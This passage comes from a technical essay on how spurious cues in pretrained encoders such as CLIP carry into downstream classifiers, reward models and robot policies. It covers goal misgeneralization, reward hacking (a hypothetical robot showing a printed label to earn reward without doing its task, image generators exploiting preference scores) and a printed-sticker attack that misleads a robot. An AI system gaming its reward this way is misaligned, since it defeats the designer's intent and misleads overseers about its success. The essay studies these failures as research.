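Suppose repairing the encoder takes 40 working days, revalidating each downstream model afterwards takes 2, and correcting a model separately takes 6. The two approaches take the same amount of work for 10 models, and repairing the encoder takes less for 11 or more. If revalidation takes 5 days per model, as it might for a medical device, the two are equal at 40 models. If it takes 6 or more, repairing the encoder always takes more work.

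A repair may fail for some models, which then also need separate correction. If the repair works for a fraction p of the models, the condition becomes n > S / (pD − R). With p = 0.8, the shared repair is the better choice when there are at least 15 models.

Planned models make repairing the encoder more attractive, because their developers have to validate them anyway. With five existing models and four planned ones, the shared repair takes 40 + 5 × 2 = 50 days, compared with 9 × 6 = 54 for correcting each model separately. If all nine models already existed, the shared repair would take 58 days.

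The choice also depends on who does the repair. A hospital with three classifiers would spend 46 days on a shared repair and 18 on separate corrections, so it has no reason to repair the encoder. If 20 such hospitals use the encoder, a repair by the supplier takes 160 days, compared with 360 for separate corrections. But if hospitals correct their models while waiting for the supplier, that work adds to the 160 days.

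### Which to choose

If the encoder is missing a core feature, it needs repair, because no downstream correction can recover that feature. Otherwise the choice depends mainly on how many models share the encoder and whether any of them needs the Clever Hans cue.

| Situation | Where to correct | How |
|---|---|---|
| A probe on balanced data still fails for one group despite plenty of examples | Encoder | Fine-tune or replace it, since pruning and projection cannot add a feature |
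| A probe on balanced data does well for every group, and few models use the encoder | Each model | Retrain the last layer |
| Many models use the encoder, and none needs the cue | Encoder | Edit it once, then refit and retest every model |
| Some models need the cue | Each model, or a second version of the encoder | Keep the original available for tasks that use the cue |
| The supplier provides only vectors | Each model | Retrain the last layer, or first whiten the vectors or project out the cue |
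| Nobody has group labels | Each model | Use ShortcutProbe if held-out data contain mistakes, and generated counterexamples if the cue is always present |
| Several cues point to the same class | Either | Correct them together and test each one separately |

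## When the downstream system pursues a goal

The downstream models so far have mostly been classifiers and detectors, which only score inputs. A robot controller or a game-playing agent also acts on what it sees, so a spurious cue can change what it tries to achieve. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated one such failure, goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training.

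### Running past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy (the network that chooses actions) to earn more reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

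An agent that ignores the coin will still get it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline that ignored it. An agent trained by a different method got it in 71.7%.

The end wall was another possible goal, since it was always beside the coin. The agent's critic, which estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going all 114 times. The policy had learned to move right, so an auditor who looked only at the critic would have identified the wrong goal.

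The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the agent earned little of it when the coin was moved. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with reward misspecification, in which a system scores highly on a reward that fails to capture what the designer wanted. Some later work, such as *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), treats the two failures as the same. The difference matters for encoders because a developer can use an encoder to build either the policy or the reward.

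### From a cue to a goal

The CoinRun agents learned from pixels, without a pretrained encoder. The proposed link between an encoder's flaw and a wrong goal has three steps:

1. Pretraining makes a cue easy to use, as it did with printed text in CLIP.
2. A policy or reward model built on the encoder learns to rely on the cue, much as a linear probe favours strong cues.
3. Further training strengthens whatever behaviour the cue rewards.

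A flawed reward model can do far more damage than misclassification, because a policy trained on it can learn to exploit the flaw. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and its reward is the similarity between the camera image and a description of the task. The score is 0.20 with the cup on the table and 0.30 with the cup on the shelf, and a printed label in view adds 0.15. A detector that reports success above 0.25 is wrong whenever the label is in view and the cup is still on the table. If that happens in 2% of images, the detector is wrong 2% of the time. A policy trained on the same score can turn the camera to the label in every attempt and get 0.35 without touching the cup, compared with 0.30 for putting the cup on the shelf with no label in view.

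A robot that both shows the label and does the task earns 0.45, so the flaw does less harm if the policy learns to do both. The danger is greatest when showing the label is much easier than doing the task, or interferes with it.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that some rewards learned from preferences had minimal error on test data, but optimising them pushed the policy into situations unlike the reward's training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward low. A good validation score is therefore weaker evidence for a reward model than for a classifier, because the policy changes which inputs the reward model receives.

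### Rewards built on encoders

In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) used CLIP's cosine similarity between the current picture and a prompt, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", as the reward. A simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses, each with a 100% success rate.

The reward also depended on things unrelated to the pose. On the kneeling task, success was 36% with the simulator's original appearance, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% when the researchers also moved the camera. Only the largest of four CLIP models worked at all. These results show that an encoder's sensitivities affect the reward. In the unsuccessful runs, however, the agent failed to learn the task rather than learning a wrong goal.

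Rocamonde and colleagues could also partly remove whatever did not distinguish the goal prompt from a neutral one, "a humanoid robot". This probably would not remove the influence of printed text, because the word "kneeling" on a sign should move CLIP's embedding towards the goal prompt, the direction the method keeps.

Developers still use such rewards. *Reward-Zero* (2026) bases its reward on a small CLIP model, which takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 2 seconds for a model that writes captions. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that similarity scores often reward behaviour that does not follow the instruction, and that these false positives hurt learning more than missing rewards do. Larger models have similar problems. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), when GPT-5 or Gemini judged a robot's progress, training failed mainly because the robot found behaviours that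 raised the judged progress without completing the task.

Image generation gives the clearest evidence for the third step. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator against several rewards, including HPS, a CLIP model fine-tuned on human preferences. With HPS as the reward, the HPS score rose, but the pictures became over-saturated and matched their prompts less well. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that HPSv2 scores kept rising after image quality collapsed at around step 160. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a generator trained against a later version, HPSv3, that added a person to a picture when the prompt asked only for a chef's hat behind a snowball. The picture still scored highly.

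Optimisation can also exploit flaws that a reward model doesn't detect. In 202 pairs of pictures, one with distortions such as duplicated limbs and one without, HPS scored the undistorted picture higher 108 times, which is about chance. Distortions appeared with every reward that Hong and colleagues tried, including one based on an object detector, so CLIP alone can't be the cause. These studies also don't show whether the preference for saturated colour came from CLIP's pretraining or from the human preferences HPS learned.

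Separating those two causes requires training different pretrained models on the same preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data, then used them to rank one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama versions ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma versions favored words about love and relationships. The pretrained models already differed in the same way before reward training.

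This is good evidence that a reward model can inherit a preference from pretraining. But preferring "freedom" to "love" is not spurious in the same sense as relying on a hospital's lettering, and Christian and colleagues did not train a policy against their reward models.

### Robot policies that follow the camera angle

Robot policies can learn to rely on a spurious cue without a reward model. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) studied policies trained to imitate demonstrations. Three such policies picked up a can of coke when told to put a spoon on a towel. The two tasks came from separate parts of the training data, with different surroundings, and the policies apparently used the scene to decide which task to do.

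Xing and colleagues blame the robot data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, asked whether the pretrained model matters too. They trained several policies on the same demonstrations of two tasks, each paired with its own camera angle or background, then swapped the pairings and counted how often each policy attempted the task that matched the cue:

| Policy | Camera angle: wrong task attempted | Camera angle: right task done | Background: wrong task attempted | Background: right task done |
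|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 17% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45% | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The first two policies share a vision-language model and differ only in whether the part that produces actions had earlier robot training. The robot training, not the encoder, must therefore account for the gap between 0% and 100% in the background tests. The encoder's effect is clearer in the camera tests, where replacing SmolVLA's vision-language model generally worsened its performance. The version with PaliGemma, the model inside π0, relied most on the camera angle. The vision-language model with the best benchmark scores produced a policy that often attempted the wrong task, so those scores are a poor guide to how a policy will perform.

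SmolVLA's 0% is not reassuring, because it completed the right task in at most 10% of the swapped tests. It mostly failed to do anything useful, whereas π0 competently reached for the wrong object, which is closer to goal misgeneralization. Imitation training rewards copying the demonstrations, so it gave neither policy an incentive to bring the cue into view.

Gerigk and colleagues also trained the visual features against a classifier trained to predict the task from them, which pushed the policy to rely on the instruction instead. In the camera test, π0's wrong attempts fell from 99% to 0%, and its success rose from 0% to 48%. Linear probes could still distinguish the two tasks using the visual features afterwards.

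### Which steps the evidence covers

| Step | Status | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder makes a cue easy to use | Shown | Planted text and logos in CLIP |
| A reward model inherits a preference from pretraining | Shown for language models, inferred for image encoders | Christian and colleagues |
| A policy relies on a cue because of its encoder | Partly shown | Gerigk and colleagues |
| Training against a reward exploits its flaws | Shown, but not traced to pretraining | Hong and colleagues |
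| One known encoder cue leads to a wrongly learned goal | Inferred | None of these studies tested it |

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) came closest to tracing how a known cue affects a system's actions. It placed printed stickers in simulated homes where a robot used CLIP to recognise objects. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 test runs, and in many cases the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. A sticker could mislead the robot even after it was out of view, because the robot had already stored the wrong label in its map. But the robot's planner was hand-written and its goal never changed, so the cue caused a recognition error with physical consequences.

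### Can varied training data override the encoder?

An encoder's biases may hardly matter if later training is varied enough. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere.

Xing and colleagues got a similar result with a real robot. They added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both camera angles, and success in swapped tests rose from 20% to 75%. They also give a formula for how strongly the task and an irrelevant factor such as camera angle are linked when two collections have nothing in common:

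link = 4 / (C + 4)

Here C measures the variety within the collections. It is the sum, over all collections, of the entropies of task and camera angle in bits. If each collection has one task and one angle, C is 0 and the link is at its maximum of 1. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common angles, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8, and the link falls to 0.33. This assumes that tasks and angles vary independently within each collection. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of angles from 2 to 10 but gave every task its own angle, success fell to zero.

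Christian and colleagues found that training reward models on about 100,000 preference pairs largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a similar number did not close the gap between either of them and Qwen. A gap also remained in another team's reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a training method designed to preserve some of the pretrained model's abilities.

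Early preferences can also affect what an agent learns later. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 96 agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze and then another. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If both goals were red, the agents learned to value the second goal's shape less than they otherwise would have. However, a model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well as one that included it. The agents were small networks without a pretrained encoder, so these results are only an analogy for pretraining.

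Pretraining might make the intended goal easier to learn. Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that the CoinRun agent's internal state did not represent the coin. An encoder trained on web images probably would represent it.

The variety also has to be in the training data of the component that learned the shortcut. In CoinRun, varied levels corrected the agent because it lost reward when it ran past a misplaced coin. If the reward model itself gives higher scores when a printed label is visible, varying the policy's surroundings won't help, because the policy still gets more reward by showing a label. The reward model needs training examples in which a label accompanies failure as often as success, and someone has to suspect the label before they can know to add them.

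### An experiment that would decide

A decisive test needs a known cue that researchers can switch off in the encoder. Printed text in CLIP qualifies, since switching off a few attention heads greatly reduces its effect:

1. Prepare three versions of one CLIP model: the original, one with the text-reading heads switched off, and a control with equally many random heads switched off.
2. Train the same small reward model on each, using the same pictures of a simulated robot succeeding and failing. Repeat this with a printed label that nearly always accompanies success, one that often does, and one that is equally common in success and failure.
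3. Train a policy against each reward model, in a simulator where the robot can bring the label into view without doing the task. With five runs per combination, this takes 45 policies. Single runs would not be enough, because Gerigk and colleagues' correction failed in one of three runs for one policy.
4. Measure how often the robot does the task and how often it shows the label, compared with a patterned patch of equal visibility.

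If policies trained with the original CLIP seek out the label even when it was equally common in success and failure, and policies trained with the edited version do not, the encoder's preference for the label persists despite varied data. If policies trained with all three versions seek the label equally often, and only when it accompanied success, the reward data caused the behavior and repairing the encoder would not help. A mixed result seems most likely, in which a weaker link between label and success is enough to make policies trained with the original CLIP seek the label.

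Testing for goal misgeneralization in Langosco and colleagues' sense requires a second version of the experiment, in which the simulator supplies a correct reward and the encoder is part of the policy. The label would always be next to the target in training and somewhere else in the test. Repeating the training with the label moved in 2% and then 10% of attempts would show how often it must move, for each encoder, before the policy learns the intended goal.
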